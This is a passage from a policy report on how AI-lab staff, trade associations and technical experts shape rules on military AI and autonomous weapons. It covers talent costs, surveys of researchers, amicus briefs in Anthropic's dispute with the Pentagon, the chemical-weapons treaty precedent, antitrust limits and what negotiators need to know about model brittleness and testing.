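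Supporters can add that nobody has to work on weapons, because a company can move objectors to other projects, as Microsoft offered to do in 2018. This is a fair answer for a product with its own team, such as a soldier's headset. It works less well for a general-purpose model, since anyone who improves Gemini also improves it for the Pentagon. The researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan complained that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people.

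Employees who oppose defence work and those who support it disagree less than their slogans suggest. Mayrhofer calls himself a pacifist but regards strictly defensive work as somewhat different. Turner did not object to Google working with lawful governments of either party, and many supporters of defence work could presumably accept his limits on autonomous targeting. Employees who have built military systems and want them to work well may know more about testing and failure than those who refused to work on them. They would be useful advisers to a delegation, but they have little reason to quarrel with their employer, so they are likely to go only if the company sends them.

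## The market for AI talent

Alex Turner's campaign at Google was an attempt to use the bargaining power of the company's scarcest researchers. A frontier lab relies on a small group of researchers for work that few others can do. Rival labs would hire them at once, so they lose little by leaving. If they object to military work, a defence contract makes them more likely to leave, and their employer has to weigh that risk when considering the contract. Managers may then refuse the contract, negotiate limits that the researchers will accept, or pay them more to stay. Managers may do so before anyone complains if they know what their staff think.

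About 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, according to a headhunter quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the hiring race. They know which data mixtures and settings worked and which failed, and they have written little of it down. When one of them leaves, a competitor gains that knowledge. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that employers therefore base their bids on what they would lose if a rival hired the person, not on what the person produces.

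### What it costs to lose a team

A rough calculation shows how scarce people have to be before their views outweigh a contract. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The calculation assumes that half of this is profit and that accepting the agreement would make a team of ten leave. It also assumes that the lab would lose a year of each person's work before a replacement was fully productive, and that it would have to pay each replacement extra to join.

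Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per worker per month, according to Kabir (2026). This report uses the annual equivalent, $1.29 million, as the value of a year's work. It assumes that the extra payment is one more year's pay for an average employee and $100 million for the most sought-after researchers. The latter figure is the largest signing bonus that Meta reportedly offered in 2025, though a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a bonus of that size.

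| Team of ten | Extra payment per replacement | Lost work per person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average staff | $1.29 million | $1.29 million | $26 million |
| Break-even with the contract | $8.7 million | $1.29 million | $100 million |
| Highest reported price | $100 million | $1.29 million | $1.01 billion |

On these assumptions, losing 39 average employees would cancel out the lab's $100 million profit, as would losing a single researcher at the highest price. Most researchers are much closer to the first row than the last. According to *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026), senior researchers at Google DeepMind generally earn between $500,000 and $2 million a year, although foreign media have reported packages of up to $300 million over four years for a few stars.

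The value of lost work is the least certain figure, because a good researcher should be worth more than their pay. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports, from the company's prospectus, that Anthropic earns about $6.6 million in revenue per employee a year. Using that figure for lost work instead raises the cost of losing ten average employees to $79 million, which is still less than the contract is worth.

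The result depends more on whether managers believe the team will leave. If they put the chance at one in five, they should count only a fifth of the cost, and the extra payment would have to reach nearly $49 million per person to outweigh the contract. One respected scientist's private threat to resign could therefore matter more than a thousand signatures from people who will probably stay.

The calculation also assumes that refusing a contract costs a lab nothing beyond the contract. Anthropic's finance chief estimated in March 2026 that the government's retaliation could cost the company billions in revenue that year. If a lab lost $2 billion in revenue and half of that were profit, refusing would cost it $1 billion, about as much as losing all ten researchers at the highest reported price. A lab that expected that loss would accept the contract unless it was almost certain that accepting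 would drive those researchers away.

### What AI workers think of military work

Bargaining power affects military contracts only if the people who have it object to them. The best evidence on whether they do comes from three surveys carried out between 2019 and 2021. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, covers people with AI skills at American companies. RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers software engineers at Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors, and graduates of leading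 computer science departments. The Pentagon paid for the RAND study (Department of Defense, *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*).

| Survey | Fieldwork | Replies | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% | 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | 160 | 4% | 38% positive about Pentagon AI projects, under 25% negative |
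| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% | 71% uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force |

The headline results appear to conflict because the researchers asked about different things. Zhang and colleagues asked about particular uses. They found that 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. On average, respondents slightly favoured logistics work.

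Aiken and colleagues asked about Pentagon-funded projects in general, then ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one hypothetical contract that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. Only 19 to 27 people read about each contract, so the 42% represents eight people. None of the contracts involved an autonomous weapon, the use that the protesters of 2026 most wanted to prevent.

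RAND found the same pattern. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two American surveys, reports that RAND's respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with using AI to audit payments, manage supply chains, help in natural disasters or shoot down unmanned weapons. They were much less comfortable with AI that recommends lethal force, even if a human makes the decision. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that at three large software companies, at least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

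With so few replies, people with strong views may be over- or under-represented in all three surveys. The people who matter most for bargaining power are also probably missing. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities. An e-mail offering a one-in-ten chance of a $250 gift card is unlikely to get a reply from someone who leads model training at a frontier lab.

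Respondents' stated plans are also a poor guide to their actions. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. About a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven, although more than 4,000 signed the letter. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and threatening to resign is easier than resigning, but the difference is still very large. When Aiken and colleagues asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract, the most common response to the battlefield projects was to avoid working on them, which a manager can accept as long as somebody else will do the work.

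No comparable survey of AI workers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but pollsters have asked the public. In February 2026, 53% of 1,976 American adults said companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth in March. Neither poll shows what the staff of a frontier lab think, and in the older surveys AI researchers trusted the military much less than the American public did.

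The older results help explain why "all lawful purposes" contracts cause so much trouble inside companies. Many employees who would gladly improve an army's supply chain strongly oppose autonomous weapons, and a contract for one model can cover both. An employer could satisfy more of its staff by separating the uses, but the Pentagon has asked suppliers not to.

### Bargaining power in 2026

AI companies have cut jobs while paying more for the people they most want. Smaller firms still offer incentives. In November 2026, the start-up Serval was offering engineers a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 holiday, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). But such offers are much smaller than those made to the most sought-after people, and they give an ordinary engineer at Google little power over which customers the company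 supplies.

Automation probably weakens ordinary engineers' leverage further. Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, according to its prospectus, as quoted in Beatrice Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). A lab loses less when an engineer leaves if computing power can replace part of that engineer's work. The few people who decide what to train and how may gain leverage, because each of their decisions now directs more automated work. They would lose that advantage if models learned to make those decisions too.

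Outside offers have multiplied, but they help employees who object to military work only if another employer has a different policy on it. Nolan reported that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted "any lawful purpose" terms or something similar. Among the leading American labs, that left Anthropic, which also supplied the military but had kept two limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI over its Pentagon agreement, joined Anthropic in August. SignalFire, a firm that analyses data on AI talent, had found in February that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI, so Anthropic was attracting them before its dispute with the Pentagon reached its peak.

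Most moves between labs have nothing to do with weapons. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures cited by 宁明亮Seerning. A company used to that much turnover may not notice if ten people leave over a military contract, or may assume, perhaps correctly, that they left for money. *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned his staff that more and more people join for money rather than the mission.

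Great wealth could make objectors bolder, because they would not need their salaries. The average Anthropic employee will be worth more than $40 million when the company's shares are listed, and at least 400 early recruits will have $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*. But employees with shares they have yet to earn or sell have a strong reason to stay for now and to avoid damaging the company. The listing also gives employees a special class of shares, but these carry votes only on "certain limited matters", while the founders get 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Employees' power over military contracts will therefore still depend mostly on their ability to leave.

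Defence-technology firms also weaken that power. An engineer who wants to build weapons can join Anduril or Helsing, and one who objects can look for a job elsewhere. As people sort themselves this way, each company ends up with fewer employees who oppose what it does. The mechanism Turner relied on still works for a very small number of people, if they are willing to leave and their managers know it, but for almost everyone else it is weaker than it was in 2018.

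### People who know both AI and weapons

The shortage of AI talent affects rule-making more directly when governments and UN bodies look for advisers. Someone who has both worked on frontier models and tested weapons could tell a delegation whether a proposed test would find the failures that matter. Very few people have done both, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and defence ministries and their contractors do most weapons testing, often in secret.

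Governments struggled to recruit AI specialists long before pay reached its present level. MITRE's *Designing a New Narrative to Build an AI Ready Workforce* (2020) urged American defence leaders to change how they presented themselves to AI researchers. *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022) described concerns that the Pentagon was still poorly placed to recruit the best researchers. UN bodies have even less to offer. Microsoft's 2025 donation of $250,000 to UNIDIR would pay for an average Anthropic employee for less than two and a half months. The institute's total voluntary contributions that year would have paid for roughly ten such employees.

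Universities used to be an obvious place to find independent advisers, but Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have together hired more than 80 professors from American universities in recent years, according to a count by The Atlantic that 钟 cites. A professor can speak at a UN meeting without asking an employer's press office. Those who join a lab may learn far more about frontier models but be less free to discuss them.

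Some people bring knowledge from companies into government without changing careers. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI based on the board's recommendations. This is one of the clearest cases of people from the technology industry helping to write rules for military AI, though the rules were national. 67% of the workers Aiken and colleagues surveyed knew nothing about the principles.

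Others have moved from government to industry. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Such moves help a company understand what armed forces need and give it better contacts among the officials who buy from it. Critics call this a revolving door, because an official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. But moving between the two is also one of the few ways to learn about both AI and military affairs, so a government that banned it would worsen its own shortage of experts. Waiting periods and public records of who moved where would reduce the conflict of interest and do less harm than a ban.

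The US Army has tried to avoid competing on pay by borrowing people part-time. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They advise the army through a unit called Detachment 201 and could keep their civilian jobs. The army gains advice it could not afford at market rates. But Palantir, Meta and OpenAI all have an interest in what the army buys, and an officer who also works for a supplier may find it hard to recommend a competitor, or a rule that would slow down sales. The executives' knowledge may influence American purchasing rules, and perhaps the position American diplomats take in Geneva, but other delegations don't benefit from it.

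People with experience of both AI and weapons may also hold different views from the rest of the industry. Aiken and colleagues found that respondents who had worked on Pentagon-funded projects were more positive about such work than those who had not. The experience may have changed their minds, or people who already approved may have taken the jobs. Either way, a delegation that insists on both kinds of experience will probably hear from people who are comfortable with defence work. They may still support limits. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, said in 2026 that no language model in its current form belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

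High pay explains why UN bodies can't hire these people, but not why labs rarely lend them. At Anthropic's average staff cost, sending an employee to the GGE's ten days of meetings in 2025 would have cost about $50,000, plus travel. Many researchers might have welcomed the chance, since those surveyed by Zhang and colleagues trusted the UN far more than their own countries' armed forces. A researcher on a package of $300 million over four years would have cost nearly $3 million for the same period, but negotiators have little need for someone who leads pretraining. An engineer who tests models and knows how they fail would be more useful to them and would cost the lab much less to send.

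## Trade associations and other joint positions

If no single lab will lend an engineer to the talks in Geneva, a trade association, which companies in one line of business pay to represent them, could send one for the whole industry. The association issues positions in its own name, usually after members have had a chance to object, and these positions don't commit any member to anything. In a joint pledge, each firm signs under its own name, so critics can hold that firm to the text.

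### Why a firm might let an association speak for it

Speaking through an association is cheap. Even at Anthropic's average staff cost, an association with 50 members could send someone to ten days of GGE meetings for about $1,000 a member, plus travel. Members also share any blame for the statement. A reporter who dislikes it has no single company to question about its contracts, and any member can say that the wording was not its own.

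An association may also get into UN meetings more easily than a company, because the UN might list a non-profit body among the NGOs, as it did with an Australian defence research centre in 2019. Ministries like associations because consulting one body is less work than consulting 50 firms.

In return, the firm gives up control of the wording. Suppose possible rules on autonomous weapons run from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a complete ban), and the strictest rules that five members would accept are 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9. If the association needs everyone's consent, it can support nothing stricter than 2. A majority vote would allow 6, but the firm at 2 might then resign, and the association would lose its subscription. Real associations work through boards and committees, and members who pay more tend to have more influence, but there is a similar pull towards the most reluctant member's position. Staff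 can also avoid the dispute by choosing a subject on which the members agree.

The rules a firm will accept depend on what it expects to happen otherwise. A firm that prefers rules with a strictness of 2 might settle for 5 if it thought governments were about to impose 8. An association's position can therefore become much stricter without any member changing its mind about weapons.

### What associations have said about military AI

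A search for trade associations' positions found none that proposed or opposed a specific rule on autonomous weapons. The search covered the UN's 2025 consultation on military AI, the recent GGE papers, evidence to British parliamentary inquiries, the publications of the British association techUK, and the American letters and briefs on Anthropic's designation. The result is least reliable for Germany, the rest of the EU and Japan, where an association would probably write for its own ministry in its own language.

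#### The UN consultation

The consultation should have been easy to answer. In February 2025 UNODA (2025) asked "civil society, the scientific community and industry" to e-mail their views within two months on military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. A company could therefore reply without mentioning those weapons.

The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) prints the views of twelve civil society groups that replied by the deadline. Its industry section has one entry, from Microsoft. It includes no submission from a trade association, though one may have replied late. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* directs readers to an online library that also holds submissions received after the deadline.

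Trade associations do respond to the UN on other subjects. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American group, commented on a UN advisory body's plans for governing AI in general, and had recently commented on the UN's Global Digital Compact and on draft guidelines in Singapore (CCIA, 2024). Its absence from the military consultation therefore cannot be due to ignorance of how the UN works.

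In its own reply, Microsoft asked for explicit international norms that separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct, with monitoring "where appropriate", and for "meaningful human judgment" in decisions on the use of force. It also wanted rules to distinguish between settings such as peacekeeping and armed conflict. But it warned against "overly prescriptive or impractical requirements" and wanted governments to build voluntary industry codes into international frameworks. Microsoft did not call for a treaty or give an example of unacceptable conduct. Nor did it discuss what a supplier should do when a military customer breaks its terms, which was the issue in the Guardian's story about the Israeli unit four months after the deadline.

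#### Britain

In 2023 a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into AI in weapon systems, which gave industry a better opportunity than most to present its view. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. One session took evidence on the military technology sector, according to the group's *The arms race towards autonomous weapons*. The UK Parliament's transcript lists four witnesses at that session, none of them representing a trade association: Courtney Bowman of Palantir, Keith Dear of Fujitsu, an analyst from RAND Europe and a professor from King's College London.

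Palantir is proud of its defence work and has little need of an association to shield it. In its *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023), the company offered to draw on its experience of building military software, and argued that people need to understand AI and autonomy in their "wider operational and normative contexts".

techUK gave evidence to a different inquiry, by the House of Commons defence committee, in January 2024. According to techUK (2024), it drew on contributions from large contractors and small firms and dealt with three matters: how the government could develop expertise in defence AI, how to bring British companies into supply chains, and how to support them under AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and the United States. The committee had asked about capacity, so it is hardly surprising that techUK answered about capacity.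 But the association has the same priorities when it chooses the subject. techUK's *DefTech* asks for a defence ministry that can buy quickly and for the government and investors to put in more money. In a later manifesto, techUK's defence board wrote that the technology war "is a reality today".

A post on techUK's website, *Navigating the ethics of AI technology in Defence*, favours "retaining essential human control" when the stakes are high. Almost every government in the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons could agree with that, including those that oppose a treaty. To help the negotiators, techUK would have to specify what human control requires in practice, for example when an operator has ten seconds to decide.

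#### The United States

American associations have written at much greater length, but about Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. On 4 March 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) told Hegseth that it was concerned about such a designation "in response to a procurement dispute". Its members include Nvidia, Amazon and Apple, and its letter did not directly name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026).

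CCIA, TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Business Software Alliance (BSA) wrote to the Trump administration at about the same time. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) lists Google and Apple among the companies they represent. According to TechNet, these associations too referred only to "a major domestic AI firm", and argued that treating it as a foreign adversary would discourage American innovation and help China sell its AI abroad. This argument suited Trump's aim of getting other countries to buy American AI.

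People who signed as individuals could be blunter because they did not have to clear the text with an association's members. A letter of 5 March to the leaders of the congressional armed services committees, published in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026), named Anthropic in its first sentence. The signatories came from national security, business, civil society and technology.

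By April the associations were naming Anthropic too. CCIA, ITI, SIIA and TechNet, though not BSA, supported the company before the appeals court in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They made much the same case to Judge Lin in June, in TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). They argued that Congress has told agencies since 1994 to buy commercial products where they can, and that these products come with commercial terms. If an agency can declare a seller a security risk because of a dispute over those terms, they said, companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worthwhile. They also argued that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires and may have violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

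The June brief never mentions autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the two issues in dispute. The associations expressed no view on whether Anthropic's limits were sensible, and conceded that the government may contract "on whatever terms it prefers". Their members include Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which had accepted much looser terms. An association could hardly defend Anthropic's limits without implying that some of its largest members had given up too much. But every member that sells to the government has an interest in fair procedure.

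The brief still matters for rules on weapons because, if courts protect a supplier from designation when it insists on its own terms, any supplier can refuse to let its model control an autonomous weapon and risk losing only the contract. The associations defended a company's freedom to set such a limit without having to say whether any company should.

The associations also gave the court technical evidence that individual members might not have wanted to give under their own names. They said that contractors use Claude to write code at every level of their software and often cannot tell afterwards which lines it wrote. Some had found no good substitute for certain tasks, and for others a replacement would take at least six months. The associations had an interest in making removal sound difficult, but a government that had to remove a faulty model from its weapons would also face the problem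 of tracing the model's output. The associations could describe this problem without revealing which contractors had it, and an association could collect failed tests for the GGE in the same way.

ACT (2026), which represents smaller app developers, told Lin's court that its members lacked the staff and money to replace their code "whenever a particular vendor falls out of favor".

### What the chemical industry did differently

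Trade associations have helped to write at least one arms control treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators in Geneva were drafting in the 1980s. The convention bans chemical weapons and allows international inspectors to check that private factories aren't making them. It had to cover private industry because many ingredients of nerve and mustard agents are also used to make pesticides, plastics and ink.

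In September 1989 Australia hosted government officials and chemical manufacturers from more than 60 countries in Canberra. The industry representatives issued a joint statement opposing chemical weapons and offering to help governments complete a treaty banning them. Around the same time, governments and companies began to hold trial inspections at working plants. These showed what inspectors had to see to rule out weapons production and which trade secrets a visit might reveal to competitors, such as the temperature or catalyst that made a process profitable.

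Much of this ended up in the convention, which states adopted in 1992. It sorts chemicals into three lists, with stricter controls on those that have fewer civilian uses. It also has an annex on confidentiality and allows "managed access", under which a site can cover equipment or switch off screens unrelated to what the inspectors are checking. The industry could accept these inspections, although it did not get everything it wanted.

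The manufacturers cooperated for several reasons. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, with ingredients and equipment from Western suppliers, and the industry did not want to be associated with the killing. It also had little income to lose, because governments made most of the weapons in their own plants. In 1990 two American suppliers, Occidental and Mobay, refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas. The government could have tried to compel them under the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth would later threaten to use against Anthropic. But that June the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons.

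The manufacturers also expected a treaty whether or not they helped, so they could either help design its inspections or leave that to diplomats. Once the treaty existed, they had a reason to want their own country to join, because it restricted trade in listed chemicals with countries that stayed out. Before the US Senate voted on ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that rejecting the treaty could cost American firms about $600 million a year in sales.

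### Two less successful attempts

The American drug industry took the opposite view of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had banned germ weapons since 1975 but had no inspectors, and from 1995 states negotiated a protocol to it. The trade association PhRMA opposed routine visits to its members' plants and wanted investigations only on good evidence of a violation. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect commercial secrets, and the negotiations collapsed.

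PhRMA's members, like the chemical manufacturers, had no wish to make weapons. But an inspector who took a sample of a microbe might carry away the product itself, which a rival could grow from a few cells. Inspections would also have proved less than at chemical plants, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a plant can clean it between the two. PhRMA probably did not defeat the protocol by itself. An industry will look more powerful than it is when it objects to a rule its government already dislikes. The US government itself doubted that the protocol would catch cheats, and it did not want foreign inspectors in its biodefence laboratories.

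Cyber security shows what can happen when a company calls for rules and states are not interested. In February 2017 Microsoft's Brad Smith proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention", under which states would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and would report software flaws to the manufacturer instead of saving them for later use. Microsoft had an obvious interest in this. Three months later the WannaCry attack spread around the world through a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret.

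No such treaty followed, but in April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies, including Facebook, Cisco and SAP, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect all their customers and not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises". Apple, Amazon and Google did not join at the launch. Well over 100 companies have now signed. The accord binds only its signatories, and each company can decide for itself which citizens and enterprises count as innocent.

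### Which of the chemical industry's reasons apply to AI

| Condition | Chemicals, 1989 | Drugs, 2001 | Cyber security, 2017 | Military AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expect binding rules anyway | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Firms earn little from the restricted use | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Frontier labs yes; defence-technology firms no |
| Inspectors would enter company premises | Yes | Yes | No | Not in the GGE's draft |
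| Outsiders can check without taking secrets | Yes, after trials | The industry thought not | Not tested | Partly |
| Staying outside costs firms money | Yes, through trade limits | No | No | No; in the US, insisting on limits can |

The second condition holds best for frontier labs such as Anthropic, which earned very little of its revenue from the Pentagon, and a rule on autonomous weapons would cover only some military uses. Anduril and Helsing, by contrast, build the kind of product that negotiators want to regulate. An association that included both kinds of company would have the same problem as the five firms above, while one that left out the defence-technology firms would be offering to restrict other companies' business.

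Outsiders can check some things about a model by sending it questions and recording the answers, without holding its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Such testing should worry an AI lab less than the theft of a microbe worries a drug company. But it would not show what an army does with the model on a classified network. Outsiders also can't sort models the way the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals, because the same model may plan deliveries and choose targets.

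The other conditions are mostly not met. Chemical companies went to Canberra because inspectors were going to visit their factories. The GGE's draft places its duties on states, so a firm that expects no inspections can leave the subject to its customers. The instrument may not be binding even on states, and the US government, these companies' most important military customer, opposes binding rules. An American AI company that worked towards a treaty would therefore be working against its government's policy, whereas the chemical manufacturers could help their government get a treaty it wanted.

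This could change even if the industry's views stayed the same. If a group of large buyers, say the European members of NATO, announced that from 2029 they would accept only AI that had passed a common test, suppliers would want to help write the test. Trial evaluations could come first, as the trial inspections did. A ministry, a supplier and outside testers could rehearse on an unclassified model and find out which records the testers needed. UNIDIR's planned guidelines for industry are the closest equivalent in military AI to the Canberra conference, but they are voluntary.

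### Antitrust law

Antitrust law gives companies another reason to be careful about acting together. The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would each be free to decide separately not to sell models for autonomous weapons, but if they agreed on it beforehand, a customer could call it a boycott. The Google and OpenAI employees who urged their leaders to stand together against the Pentagon were asking for the kind of joint action that can draw antitrust scrutiny.

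A good cause may not protect companies from antitrust law if they jointly refuse to supply weapons. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay, refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. Many people thought the fees were disgracefully low, and the city raised them. The Supreme Court still held in 1990 that the boycott was illegal. AI companies could reply that the lawyers wanted more money for themselves, while a refusal to supply weapons earns the companies nothing. That argument has some chance, because in 1982 the court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, but few general counsels would want to be the first to test it.

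In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the question in *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

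The lawsuit and the Chamber's survey both concern AI development in general, not weapons. A joint limit on one military use would restrict far less trade than a slowdown of the whole industry, so it should be easier to defend. But a limit on sales to the Pentagon would harm a specific buyer with the legal resources to challenge it.

Antitrust law is a much weaker reason for staying out of rule-making. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. An association can therefore ask Congress to restrict autonomous weapons or urge the State Department to support a treaty. Lower courts have disagreed about whether the protection covers appeals to foreign governments, so a cautious lawyer might hesitate to approve a speech to foreign delegates in Geneva. Working through standards bodies is riskier.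 In 1988 the Supreme Court refused this protection to a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to block approval of plastic conduit. Firms that write a technical standard together have to leave room for rivals who could meet it in another way.

Antitrust law helps explain what associations leave out. Their lawyers commonly warn members not to discuss prices, customers or the terms on which each would sell. A committee of AI companies could safely discuss human control in general, but not the clauses each company would refuse to sign for the Pentagon. People drafting rules would most like to see those clauses.

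In Europe, a treaty would make it easier for companies to cooperate. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2023, competitors can generally agree to respect a sufficiently precise prohibition in a binding international treaty, such as the ban on child labour, without breaking EU competition law. A binding protocol on autonomous weapons might likewise let AI suppliers lawfully agree to refuse sales, but a voluntary declaration would not.

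## Which technical expertise reaches negotiators

Antitrust law would not stop a company from sending an engineer to Geneva to explain how AI systems fail, but what delegates learn depends on which experts they hear from. An engineer who trains image classifiers may never have watched a soldier use one, and an officer who has run hundreds of live trials may not know why the software behaved differently after its last update. The GGE's mandate for 2024 to 2026 called for expertise on "technological aspects" but did not specify which ones.

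### What negotiators need to know

Models often fail in conditions missing from their training data. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call this "brittleness" and note that a change a person would consider irrelevant can cause it. A targeting model trained on images of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. A weapon may also do badly in the tropics, even if its training data included them, because its developers tested it only in temperate Europe and kept adjusting it until it did well there. A delegate who asked only whether the training data were varied would miss this second problem.

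Updates cause similar trouble because a new version can fix one error and introduce another. The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS calls for states to review any modification that has "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because the word might exempt too many modifications from review. To judge that dispute, a delegate would need to know how often small changes to a model have large effects, and whether anyone can predict which ones will. Developers know the most about this, but even they often learn what a change does only by testing it.

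Testing can also prove less about AI than about older weapons. A conventional missile behaves the same way given the same inputs, so engineers can measure its performance repeatably. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for SIPRI, explain that it is hard to prove mathematically that a machine learning system is reliable. Testers therefore rely on simulations and field trials, which show only some of the ways a system might fail.

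How soldiers react to a machine's advice also matters, and software firms may know little about this. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and that the Patriot crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Armed forces and the psychologists who work with them know most about such mistakes.

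Negotiators also need to know what outsiders can verify independently. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable test exists for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

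### One rule worked through

In July 2026 the GGE's draft report included a clause requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted to keep the clause because it supports a separate ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

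States discussed the clause at the session that began on 31 August. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), an automatic transcript of one sitting, records the United Kingdom saying that none of these terms has a distinct legal meaning. The United Kingdom added that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing how an AI system produced an output, not to finding the person responsible. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". Twelve delegations and observers spoke, but none gave an error rate, a test result or an example of an update that had gone wrong.

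But nobody can decide what "sufficiently" should mean without such facts. Suppose the rule requires users of an autonomous weapon to sufficiently understand its effects, and to be able to predict them and explain why it chose a target, and the weapon is a loitering munition that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them without further approval. Negotiators would need at least the following facts.

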